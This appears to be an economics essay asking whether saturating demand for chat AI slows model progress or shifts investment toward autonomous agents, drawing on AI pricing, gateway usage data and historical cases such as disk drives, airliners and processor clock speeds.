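# Whether saturating demand slows AI progress or turns it toward autonomy

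## The question and the terms it turns on

Companies that develop large AI models sell access to them and spend much of the revenue, along with a good deal of investors' money, on training the next ones. If buyers lose interest in better models, that spending may fall or go elsewhere. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, told reporters at a dinner in San Francisco in August 2025 that the models had "already saturated the chat use case" and were "not gonna get much better" at it. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), the fullest account of the remark, also quotes him as saying that models in general were "still getting better at a rapid rate". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6 after the rocky rollout* reports that, beyond chatbots, OpenAI was betting on agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks over long periods.

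Altman's remark illustrates the question but is poor evidence for any answer to it. He was talking about how well models chat, not what anyone would pay for a model that chats better. He also had some reason to suggest that chat had little left to gain. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and cut off access to older models, which set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at coding and creative writing, but many users cared more about warmth than capability. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) recounts that they wanted the older GPT-4o back because they found the new model cold.

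Other things Altman said that evening point the opposite way and suggest that OpenAI was short of chips, but not obviously short of customers. He said that revenue from OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models, had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch. He also told the reporters that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them.

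In December 2025 Altman told Kantrowitz, in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, that "the main thing consumers want right now is not more IQ," though he added that enterprises still wanted more. *Wait, Chat Is Dead?* (Battelle, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from June 2026 in which a senior OpenAI executive declared that "chat is dead" and colleagues described a personal agent to replace it. In October the head of ChatGPT, Thibault Sottiaux, predicted that agents would soon take most actions on the internet, according to *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (nextbigwhat, 2026). All of these statements come from one seller describing its own strategy. They make it fairly clear that OpenAI wants to move toward agents, but they don't establish that saturating demand for chat is the reason, since agents might have looked like the better business anyway.

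### How companies sell AI

Most individuals who pay for AI pay by subscription. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, published when the company launched its cheapest paid plan worldwide, lists monthly prices of $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro, alongside a free version. OpenAI has since split Pro into plans at $100, $200 and $500, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Each plan includes a usage allowance, and subscribers who run out can buy credits for some features.

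A more expensive subscription usually buys several things. OpenAI's plan comparison from the time of the GPT-5.5 models listed a stronger reasoning model for Pro subscribers and five or twenty times more usage than Plus. Moving from $100 to $200 buys more usage, and moving to $500 adds a much faster mode. So someone who upgrades may not care about getting a more capable model. The price data also don't show how much people on the free version would be willing to pay.

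Software developers and many businesses pay by use instead. They are charged by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. Sellers quote separate prices per million input tokens (what the model reads) and per million output tokens (what it writes). They also sell models in tiers, from cheap and fast to expensive and most capable. The top tier is normally a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models on sale at a given date. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, doubles the price with each step up its range. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for the top model, its *Claude Fable 5.2*.

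| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | What Anthropic suggests it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | Simple tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | Most routine work inside customers' products |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | Most everyday coding and knowledge work, including long-running jobs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | The hardest technical work, sometimes lasting days |

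OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the same price as Fable 5.2. OpenAI's price range has been far wider, though. In the earlier GPT-6 generation, it charged a hundred times as much per token for Astra as for Luna, the smallest of the three models.

A 300-word question with a 600-word answer uses about 400 input tokens and 800 output tokens. That exchange costs less than half a cent on Haiku 4.5 and about three and a half cents on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's sample bill for a one-hour coding session lists 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At the prices in the table, that session would cost about 13 cents on Haiku and a dollar on Fable, before a small charge for running time. Fable costs about eight times as much as Haiku in both cases, but the session uses more than fifty times as many tokens as the exchange. A seller can therefore earn much more from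 each customer who moves from questions to sessions, without raising prices.

### Chatbots, agents and time horizons

A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. An agent takes a goal and works toward it through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. Tara Seshan, who leads product work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, makes much the same distinction in an interview summarised by the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 in *OpenAI产品负责人谈AI“第三时代”*. Seshan adds a third stage, an AI colleague that works alone for a while, takes feedback and carries on. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, describes a similar stage, "proactive AI" that runs constantly in the background, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase*.

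The boundary is blurry because agents differ in how often they check in with a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent works on its own virtual computer and can complete a task from start to finish, but *Introducing ChatGPT agent* says that it asks permission before any consequential action and that the user can stop it at any point. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for much less closely supervised engineering work, which runs for days while the model coordinates hundreds of subordinate agents. The two differ in autonomy, the ability to finish long tasks without human help along the way.

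Researchers measure a model's autonomy by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually more often on shorter ones. The model itself might finish such a task in ten minutes, and a model that runs for three days does not necessarily have a three-day time horizon. Most employers would require a success rate well above 50%, so the tasks a business can safely hand over are shorter than the 50% time horizon.

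### Willingness to pay and price elasticity

Willingness to pay for capability is the extra amount a buyer would pay for a better model on a given task, other things equal. Suppose an accounting firm would pay up to $30 a month for its current model to write client letters and $31 for a stronger one. To check tax filings, it would pay up to $50 for the current model and $250 for the stronger one. Its willingness to pay for capability is then $1 on letters and $200 on filings. Demand saturation on a set of tasks means that buyers would pay little or nothing more for further capability on those tasks. The firm's demand is therefore close to saturated on letters but far from saturated on filings. Testing the claim that "demand for AI is saturated" requires specifying the tasks.

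Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the price of a million tokens falls 10%, from $10 to $9, and a company that was buying 100 million tokens a month now buys 120 million, or 20% more. Its elasticity is about 2, and its monthly bill rises from $1,000 to $1,080. If it had bought only 105 million, its elasticity would be about 0.5 and its bill would have fallen to $945.

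People confuse the two ideas, and the mistake matters here. The accounting firm might respond to cheap tokens by writing five times as many letters, all with the cheapest model. Its elasticity would be high, but its willingness to pay for a better letter-writer would still be a dollar. Booming use of AI is therefore compatible with saturated demand for capability. Refuting saturation requires showing that buyers choose stronger models, or pay more for them, when a weaker one is on offer.

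### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from a tired market for chat to a forecast about AI risk goes like this:

1. On everyday tasks, such as drafting, summarising and answering questions, buyers stop paying for more capability.
2. Developers' investment follows what buyers pay for.
3. Then one of two things happens:
   - (3a) the training of stronger models slows; or
   - (3b) investment moves to autonomous work.
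4. The risks that forecasters worry about depend heavily on autonomy.

Premise 1 is only about everyday tasks, so it could be true and still matter little to developers if most of their revenue comes from other tasks. Altman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's API business had grown faster than ChatGPT in 2025, which is some reason to think that revenue is shifting toward those other tasks. We would need usage data to determine how buyers divide their use between everyday and harder tasks.

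Premise 2 doesn't fit the AI industry well, although it looks like common sense. "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company," Altman said at the August dinner, where he also expected OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers. Training on that scale costs far more than present customers cover. The premise is more plausible if it refers to what developers and their investors expect buyers to pay some years from now, but weak demand would then take longer to affect spending, because a weak year for chat need not change anyone's expectations about 2030. Altman also said that most of the new capacity was for inference, which means running existing models, so not all of the spending is a bet on better ones.

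Premise 4 rests on a difference in who acts. A chatbot's mistake does harm only if a person reads the answer and acts on it, whereas an agent sends the email or deletes the file itself, and one that works for days does so with few human checks. The word "heavily" allows for dangers that don't require autonomy. For example, Anthropic restricts what Fable 5.2 will do in biology and cybersecurity because a person could misuse it to build weapons or mount attacks, and a model that only answers questions might already help with some of that.

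People draw three different conclusions from these premises. The slowdown view is that saturated demand reduces investment in stronger models and so slows capability trends. Its premises are 1 and 2, and its conclusion is 3a. If premise 4 is also right, the slowdown is mildly good news about risk, assuming autonomy improves mainly because models in general do. The redirection view starts from the same two premises but ends at 3b, which is that developers who can't charge more for a better chat answer put their money into agents that do long tasks alone. In that case, if premise 4 is right, saturated demand brings the danger closer.

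The no-plateau view denies premise 1, holding that demand for capability is not levelling off and that the apparent signs of a plateau have other causes. Its defenders can point to the models that OpenAI could not offer for lack of chips, since buyers can't show that they want a model nobody will sell them. They can still accept premise 2, in which case they will expect money to keep flowing into both stronger models and agents. Others could accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, because they think rivalry between developers or faith in a distant payoff drives the spending. They should expect saturation neither to slow progress much nor to turn it much toward autonomy.

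Saturating demand can partly slow AI progress and partly turn it toward autonomy. For example, a developer might plan to raise its training budget from $100 million to $200 million and spend $40 million of that on autonomy. If chat revenue disappoints, it might raise the budget only to $150 million but spend half of it, $75 million, on autonomy. It would then be spending 25% less on training than planned, but nearly twice as much on autonomy.

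Real budgets don't divide so neatly, because one underlying model often serves both purposes. Seshan says that the part of ChatGPT meant for office work runs on the machinery of Codex. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company was concentrating on its core language models and expected much better ones within the year. If building a better agent requires a stronger general model, a developer that turns toward autonomy has to keep training stronger models too, and 3b leaves much less room for 3a than the two-way choice suggests.

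## What saturation means, and what happened in other industries

People call at least four different things saturation when they talk about AI, and they often use evidence for one to argue for another.

The most familiar kind of saturation is in benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. If one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99, the scores don't show whether the successor is slightly better or far better, or whether anyone would pay for the difference.

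A buyer can also have as many tokens as they want. Someone who asks a chatbot six questions a day, and would not ask a seventh even if it were free, will not ask more when the price falls. They may still pay a lot for better answers, especially if a question is about something serious, such as a tumour.

Other buyers want more tokens but not a more capable model. When tokens get cheap, for example, the accounting firm has the cheapest model write more letters. Only buyers like this fit the claim that people have stopped paying for capability on everyday tasks.

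Finally, a whole economy can reach a point where more intelligence adds little output because there aren't enough machines, buildings and physical labor to make use of it.

### When physical inputs are scarce

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, work out the economy-wide version. They divide production into a physical input, P, and an intelligence input, I, and combine the two with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, a standard tool in economics:

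Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output and τ is the weight on the physical input. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is between 0 and 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, like a cook and a recipe, and a shortage of either limits output.

With equal weights (τ = 0.5), an exponent of −1 and a physical input fixed at 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1 + 1/I). Raising intelligence from 1 to 10 then increases output from 1 to 1.82. Raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.16, and output never exceeds 2, however high intelligence goes. With an exponent of 0.25, which Kording and Marinescu use for a scenario in which the inputs are substitutes, output has no upper limit.

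| Intelligence (I) | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 120 |
| No limit | 2 | No ceiling |

Their examples make the negative exponent plausible. AI might improve teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a classroom. Smarter controllers can reduce waste in a car factory only until the machines reach their mechanical limits.

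But the height of the ceiling depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu take ρ from an estimate of how easily capital replaces labor in American manufacturing, which gives about −0.67. They chose their baseline weight of 0.2 to illustrate a particular path of wages. With those values, and one unit of each input at the start, output could grow about elevenfold before it hit the ceiling. Across the range of weights they try, the ceiling runs from about five times the starting level to more than thirty. At thirty times the starting level, the ceiling probably wouldn't affect companies selling AI for a long time.

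The evidence that returns are already flattening is weak. Kording and Marinescu cite Danish records in which chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time, and an American survey from late 2024 in which users of generative AI reported saving 5.4%. A physical bottleneck could explain such small savings, but so could early chatbots and users who were still learning. Kording and Marinescu themselves list training and institutional inertia among the things that slow adoption.

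Scarce physical inputs would not by themselves mean that buyers had stopped paying for better AI. In the worked case, doubling intelligence from 10 to 20 still adds about 5% to output. For an economy that produces $10 trillion a year, that is $500 billion, and buyers together would be willing to pay a good part of it. But sellers might not be able to collect that much. If competition sets the price of each input at the value its last unit adds, then raising intelligence from 1 to 10 cuts its share of income from a half to an eleventh, and its total income by two-thirds, even though output nearly doubles.

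### Good enough for what?

Showing that a buyer is saturated is surprisingly hard, even on a small task. Recipes are the easiest case. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether a model needs to settle open mathematical conjectures to supply a taco recipe. Kording and Marinescu know of no recipe that dramatically improves the enjoyment of food. The cook tastes the result the same evening, so they would easily notice a real difference between models. They would probably pay close to nothing for a model that writes better recipes.

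An appeal against a parking fine is different, though it looks similar. Suppose the fine is $60, a letter from a cheap model wins 40% of the time and a letter from the best model wins 50%. The better letter is worth $6 more on average and, at Anthropic's prices, costs about three cents more to write. The motorist should use the best model, but someone who appeals one fine in five years has no way to discover that the odds differ, and won't buy a more expensive subscription to gain $6. If the appeal depends on a photograph of a sign hidden by a tree, however, the quality of the letter makes no difference, and the motorist is right not to care which model writes it. An observer who saw only which model the motorist chose couldn't tell the two situations apart.

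The gap between what people will pay for a better model and what they would gain from it is wider for medical advice. Suppose one model gives dangerously wrong advice in four conversations out of a hundred and another in one, and both write with the same confidence. Users who can't see the errors will pay nothing to avoid them. Because saturation is defined by willingness to pay, their demand is saturated, even though the better model would spare three people in a hundred from harm. Their demand can grow again without any change in the models. A well-publicised comparison of error rates might be enough to revive it, as might a hospital that buys on its patients' behalf and counts the mistakes.

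Some tasks have an accuracy threshold. Suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a month, a wrong payment costs it $200, and a clerk can check a payment for $1. If a model is right 99% of the time, unchecked errors would cost an average of $2 per invoice, so the company has the clerk check every one. At 99.9%, the average falls to 20 cents, so the company stops checking and saves $8,000 a month. Improving from 98% to 99% saves nothing, because the clerk still checks every invoice. A seller offering this company a series of better models would see no interest until accuracy passed 99.5%, the point where errors cost as much as checking, and could easily conclude before then that the company had all the capability it wanted.

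A model may be "good enough" for a task, or only for what users have learned to ask for. To find out which, researchers could first run the same request on a stronger model. If the user doesn't prefer the new answer, the old model was good enough for that request. The user would then keep the stronger model for six months, and researchers would check how the requests had changed. Someone who once asked for a taco recipe might now ask for a week of dinners planned around two allergies and a budget, with the groceries ordered. In that case, the old model was good enough only for what the user was in the habit of asking. Most data on usage and prices can't be used to detect this, because they record what people ask of the models they already have.

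### Christensen's theory of overshoot

The best-known account of products that improve beyond what buyers can use comes from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) compared how fast manufacturers improve their products with how much improvement customers in a given part of the market can use over the same period. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates the idea that in many markets products improve faster than customers can absorb, so a product that was once not good enough eventually offers more than they can use. Christensen called this overshoot. It lets newcomers enter the market with products that are worse on the traditional measure but smaller, cheaper or easier to use.

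Michael Bass of Hewlett-Packard and Christensen wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2002) that once customers are satisfied with a product's performance, they won't pay a premium for more of it, but they will pay one for a product that is unusually reliable, suits their particular needs or arrives quickly and conveniently. In their example, personal computers, Apple's early machines led on performance. Once ordinary computers could handle word processing and spreadsheets, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard earned a premium for dependability. By the mid-1990s nearly every maker's machines were dependable, and Dell rose to the top by building computers to order and delivering them within days.

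This sequence is harder to apply to language models, because making fewer mistakes is a large part of being a more capable model, whereas a computer's reliability was largely separate from its speed. The company with the invoices wants reliability, and it may need a stronger model to get it. The theory has still been popular in AI. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?*, from November 2026, looks for overshoot in an index of developers' usage.

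Overshoot need not end progress, either. Adner and Levinthal (2001) model buyers who get less from each successive improvement in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*. They suggest that such "technologically satisfied" consumers can help explain a stage, common in digital products, in which performance keeps rising while the price stays the same. Sellers have a reason to keep improving their products because a buyer who won't pay extra for the better of two products will still choose it if they cost the same. A satisfied market might then keep getting better models each year without paying more for them.

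### Disk drives

Christensen's original case was disk drives. In 1974 a typical mainframe computer came with about 130 megabytes of disk. That figure grew 15% a year over the next fifteen years, while the capacity of the average new 14-inch drive, the size that mainframes used, grew 22% a year. Over a decade, 15% growth multiplies capacity by four and 22% growth by more than seven. The gap was wider in desktop computers, where capacity per machine grew about 25% a year and the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew about 50%. At those rates, capacity per machine grows ninefold in ten years and drive capacity nearly sixtyfold.

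Progress in disk drives changed direction but didn't slow. Engineers kept packing more data into each square inch of disk, from 12 megabits in 1981 to 1,100 in 1995, which let them make drives smaller as well as increase their capacity. Minicomputer makers had no use for the first small drives. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, compared with 60 for an 8-inch drive, and cost four times as much per megabyte. But it suited desktop computer makers because it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000.

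Demand caused this turn, but the demand came mostly from new buyers with different needs, not from satisfied customers. When Seagate, which had introduced the 5.25-inch drive, showed its customers a 3.5-inch prototype in 1985, they wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte, and Seagate cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, a newer firm, then built a business on 3.5-inch drives by selling them mainly for portable and compact computers, while the old buyers still wanted more capacity. The 3.5-inch drives did not hold enough for an ordinary desktop machine until later.

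Christensen's measure of demand is also open to question. He treated the disk capacity of the median-priced computer as the capacity users demanded. That measure shows what people bought at the prices of the day, but someone who bought 40 megabytes might well have filled 400 at lower prices. Counting which AI models people buy would have the same weakness.

### Airliners

Raffel compares AI with aviation, where progress on one prominent measure did stop, drawing on a talk by the writer and programmer Maciej Cegłowski. Before Boeing developed the 747 around 1965, airliners had been getting faster and larger for many years, and some people thought commercial space travel was close. Boeing put its main effort into a supersonic airliner and treated the 747 as a lesser project. Some sixty years later, airliners still largely resemble the 747. Raffel says this is because supersonic aircraft cost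 too much to build and fly, they make loud booms, and passengers don't think halving the flight time is worth the extra expense.

This explanation combines demand with physics. Someone who values an hour at $100 would pay $350 to take three and a half hours off a seven-hour flight. If the supersonic ticket costs $3,000 more, that passenger takes the slower plane but would still like to go faster, so demand for speed is not saturated. Some passengers did pay extra to fly on Concorde, which operated until 2003. The main obstacle was the cost of going faster, which was due in large part to physics. The sonic boom has little to do with demand, because it bothers people under the flight path, who aren't the customers. Progress in speed stopped, but aircraft makers kept improving fuel use and running costs.

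Whether AI will follow the same course depends on what better models cost. Raffel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training frontier models rises about fivefold a year, which supports the comparison. But Raffel also cites Epoch's estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which reduces it to an eighth in two years. Supersonic flight never improved at a comparable rate. If it had, the $3,000 supplement would have fallen to $375 in two years, and the passenger might have paid it.

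Raffel also gives an example of wasted capability. The programmer Simon Willison asked Fable, Anthropic's top model, to fix a small display bug, and it built an entire framework for running the app and taking screenshots before changing two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and asks what users gain from the extra capability apart from the chance to be lazy. That chance can be valuable, because setting up suitable tools takes someone's time, and Christensen expected satisfied buyers to pay for convenience.

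### Processor clock speed

Processors are the hardest case in which to separate weak demand from physical limits, because both seemed to arrive at about the same time. Christensen records that Intel raised clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, by about 20% a year, from 8 megahertz in 1979 to 133 megahertz in 1994. By 2002 Bass and Christensen thought the fastest chips were faster than most people needed for word processing, email and the web. Windows XP, then Microsoft's newest operating system, ran well on a chip about half as fast as Intel's best. Forrest (2002) likewise wrote in *The Forrest Curve*, a message reposted to an internet newsgroup every year, that fewer and fewer users thought their computers were too slow.

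Clock speeds did then stall. An article in Communications of the ACM had forecast that the processor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz, but typical desktop chips that year ran at about 3. Engineers blamed electrical power, though someone who knew only the theory of overshoot would probably credit satisfied customers. In the talk *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Intel executive Gelsinger (2001) warned of "fundamental power limitations" and urged the industry to look for other ways to improve its chips. The Communications article also identified power as the challenge, and its author was sure that performance would always be needed. A later article in ACM Queue reported that progress in conventional processor cores had essentially stopped for the same physical reason.

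The industry shifted to putting several cores on each chip, and Kording and Marinescu report that computers still become roughly twice as fast every two years. Bass and Christensen had expected the most demanding work to move to separate or special-purpose processors, and much of it did, including the training of AI models. Many buyers of those processors want as much performance as they can get. In a 1996 retrospective, an industry newsletter asked what people would do with all the performance that chips were gaining. The computer engineer Gordon Bell's reply, *Many New Applications Will Emerge*, has proved largely right. Demand from PC owners who had enough speed for writing letters was a poor predictor of how much the world would spend on computing.

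Even Bass and Christensen didn't expect overshoot to slow the technology. In IEEE Spectrum, they predicted that chips would keep improving at the usual pace for at least another fifteen years, and that leading manufacturers would have little choice but to invest ever more heavily, though this would no longer be enough to succeed. They were predicting which firms would prosper, so their argument gives little support for inferring a slowdown in AI from a satisfied market for chat.

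### The critics, and how far the comparison goes

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They took 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had presented as examples and consulted one or more experts on each. In 60 of them, the experts thought that established firms were not giving customers more than they needed, and were not likely to. When asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, one doctor replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" Only seven of the 77 cases fit all four elements of the theory as King and Baatartogtokh defined it.

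Opinions from one or a few experts per case are weak evidence, but the sample should have favoured the theory, since its proponents had picked the cases. In computing, the most relevant industry here, King and Baatartogtokh had expected overshoot to be common, but their experts considered it infrequent. As office networks became faster, customers found ways to use the extra bandwidth. Apple used the 1984 Macintosh's powerful processor to run a graphical interface, which helped people who found computers difficult. These buyers might have looked satisfied shortly before the improvement, because nobody had yet shown them how they could use it.

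Christensen and colleagues describe a defence of the theory by the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman, who suggested in reply to King and Baatartogtokh that overshoot is not core to it. The theory might then still explain why leading firms fail, but we could no longer infer from it that their customers had had enough, which is the part that matters most for AI. The theory's predictions have a mixed record. Christensen and colleagues count correct forecasts for four of the six industries in a 2004 book. But MIT Sloan Management Review recounts that Christensen and a colleague expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace larger ones, and manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives.

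AI also spreads through its market differently from small disk drives. A teaching case, *Seagate–Quantum*, contrasts products that start with low-end or new customers and work upward, as those drives did, with products that sell first to the most demanding customers, as Intel's Pentium 4 did. New AI capabilities have mostly followed the Pentium 4's path. Raffel mentions reports that small open models running on modest home computers are now nearly as useful for coding as late-2025 frontier models. A buyer who has watched that happen may want what today's frontier model can do but wait for the price to fall, because a cheap equivalent will probably arrive within a year or so.

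Finally, a language model's capability can't be captured in a single number the way disk capacity, airspeed and clock speed can. The same model can be far better at recipes than anyone needs and still not good enough to pay invoices unchecked. A developer that improves its model at paying invoices will usually improve it at other tasks too, including those where nobody needed it to be better.

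## Which tasks still draw buyers to the strongest models

Premise 1 is that buyers have stopped paying for more capability on everyday tasks. Much of the public evidence comes from gateways, companies that let software developers use many AI companies' models through one account. A gateway's customers can easily switch models, and its records show which ones they choose. OpenRouter, the leading gateway, publishes token counts for the most popular models every day.

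Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, analysed data from OpenRouter and from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They collected each model's daily usage from January to early December 2025, and prices going back to July 2023, from OpenRouter's web pages. The Azure data showed how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. The researchers measured capability with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics and coding. They could match only about half of OpenRouter's models to the index, but those models handled 87% of the tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4, which led the market for roughly a year, scores 0.24, while the best model on sale in December 2025 scored above 0.7.

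### Stronger models for code, weaker ones for translation

OpenRouter sorts a random sample of requests by subject. In the 30 days to December 6, 2025, the models people used had an average score, weighted by tokens, of 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues also found that much weaker models dominated role-play, in which people act out stories with fictional characters. This fits premise 1 fairly well, since trivia and translation are everyday tasks and most programming isn't.

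Demirer and colleagues describe programming as relying on models close to the frontier, which overstates it a little, since programming's score of 0.51 is far below the frontier's 0.7. Across all tasks, the median token went to a model scoring 0.44, and about 90% of tokens went to models scoring roughly 0.6 or less, well below the best available. The researchers conclude that for many uses, the gains from frontier models don't appear to justify the higher prices.

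That conclusion is weaker than a claim of saturation, because buyers may want a better model but not at its price, like the airline passengers who would have liked to fly faster. In these data, a model that scores 0.1 higher costs about 50% more on average, so many buyers who stay with weaker models may still see some value in better ones.

The index also has limits as a measure of what buyers want. Demirer and colleagues warn that an improvement at one point on the scale may be worth more than an equal improvement at another. None of the eight benchmarks tests translation or role-play. A low average score among the models used for translation therefore shows that people translating don't pay for skill at mathematics and code, but they may well be using the best model for translation on sale.

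The prices people pay for different tasks don't clearly rise with the stakes. Customers working on search engine optimisation, which means getting web pages to rank higher in search results, paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens. Those doing translation paid 17 cents, and those doing legal work paid 16, even though a mistake in a contract is usually more serious than a badly ranked web page. Legal work is a small category on OpenRouter, though, so a few large customers doing something simple, such as sorting documents, could have pulled the average down.

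In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used OpenRouter's internal records of about 100 trillion tokens, but did not have access to the text of the requests. Some work for OpenRouter and others for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they have an interest in how people read the results, but the counts come from OpenRouter's logs. They found that finance, health, academic work and marketing all cost more than the median of 73 cents per million tokens, while role-play cost less and programming was close to the median. They suggest people pay more in fields like health because they need accuracy.

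However, price per token is a poor guide to which model someone chose. Input tokens cost less than output tokens, and programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 input tokens. Sellers also give a large discount on text that the model has recently processed. A programmer can therefore use an expensive model and still pay a moderate price per token.

Programmers mostly kept paying for expensive models, while role-players left for cheaper ones within six months. Anthropic's models are relatively expensive, but they took more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. In role-play, the share of tokens going to closed models, which customers can reach only through their developers or licensed partners, fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the end of October. Customers had moved to open-weight models, which anyone can download,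 so many companies can host the same model and compete on price. Price may not have been the only reason, because open models also tend to have fewer restrictions on content.

### A stable average price, and then a steep fall

During 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid a fairly stable average of about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, while the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, so customers could have kept the capability they had in January and paid much less. On average, they instead paid about the same and got better models. Demirer and colleagues read this as consistent with demand for superior intelligence, and it looks like good evidence against a plateau.

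But the mix of tasks changed. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Suppose programmers paid $3 per million tokens at the start of the year and everyone else paid 75 cents. The average would have been about $1. If both prices then halved while programming grew to half of all tokens, the average would still be 94 cents. The average can therefore stay stable while prices fall for every task, so its stability doesn't show that anyone was paying more for better translation or trivia.

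The average price per token did fall 84% between early January and late November 2026. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), paid tokens grew 52-fold over that period while spending grew 8.4-fold. The price fell partly because agents came to account for most of the traffic. An agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step, and much of that text is billed at the discounted rate for repeated input, which is about an eighth of the price of new input.

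Cheaper tokens don't necessarily make work cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculates that quality-adjusted token prices fell by about half each year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling. Models that reason at length before answering had increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of each token fell.

Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues also used this to estimate a price elasticity, comparing how many tokens each host sold as prices changed from day to day. In their preferred estimate, a host that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens. They compared hosts of the same model because better models both cost more and sell more, which can hide the effect of price. When they didn't allow for differences between models, the elasticity was only 0.55.

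The elasticity for the whole market is probably well below 1.1, because customers can switch hosts far more easily than they can find new uses for AI. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many customers, partly by price, so it accounts for some of the apparent sensitivity. If the market's elasticity is below one, a price cut reduces total spending in the short run. Demirer and colleagues say the effect over several years could be quite different, since companies take time to decide how to use AI. The growth in spending during 2026 is consistent with this, although many customers would have started using AI even if prices had not changed.

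None of this is direct evidence for or against premise 1. The estimate compares sellers of identical models, so it can't show whether anyone would pay more for a better model.

### Shares of tokens and shares of money

Open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Demirer and colleagues had found it striking that so few customers used open models despite their much lower prices, but this is largely no longer the case. In early December 2026 the most popular model in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, with 78 trillion tokens a week. Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth with about 10 trillion. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, was in the top ten.

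Spending is much less lopsided, with closed models still taking nearly three-quarters of the money on OpenRouter. The pattern is similar on another gateway, run by Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. The table takes Vercel's June figures from its *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) and the August ones from Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

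| Gateway and month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price per token, relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About a tenth or less |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | About an eighth |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | Just over a quarter | Between a tenth and an eighth |

Spending is a better measure than token counts for testing premise 1. A shop might use a cheap model to sort ten million product reviews and a strong one to check fifty supplier contracts. Nearly all its tokens would go to the cheap model, so token counts would make the shop look saturated even if it cared far more about the contracts and spent most of its budget on them.

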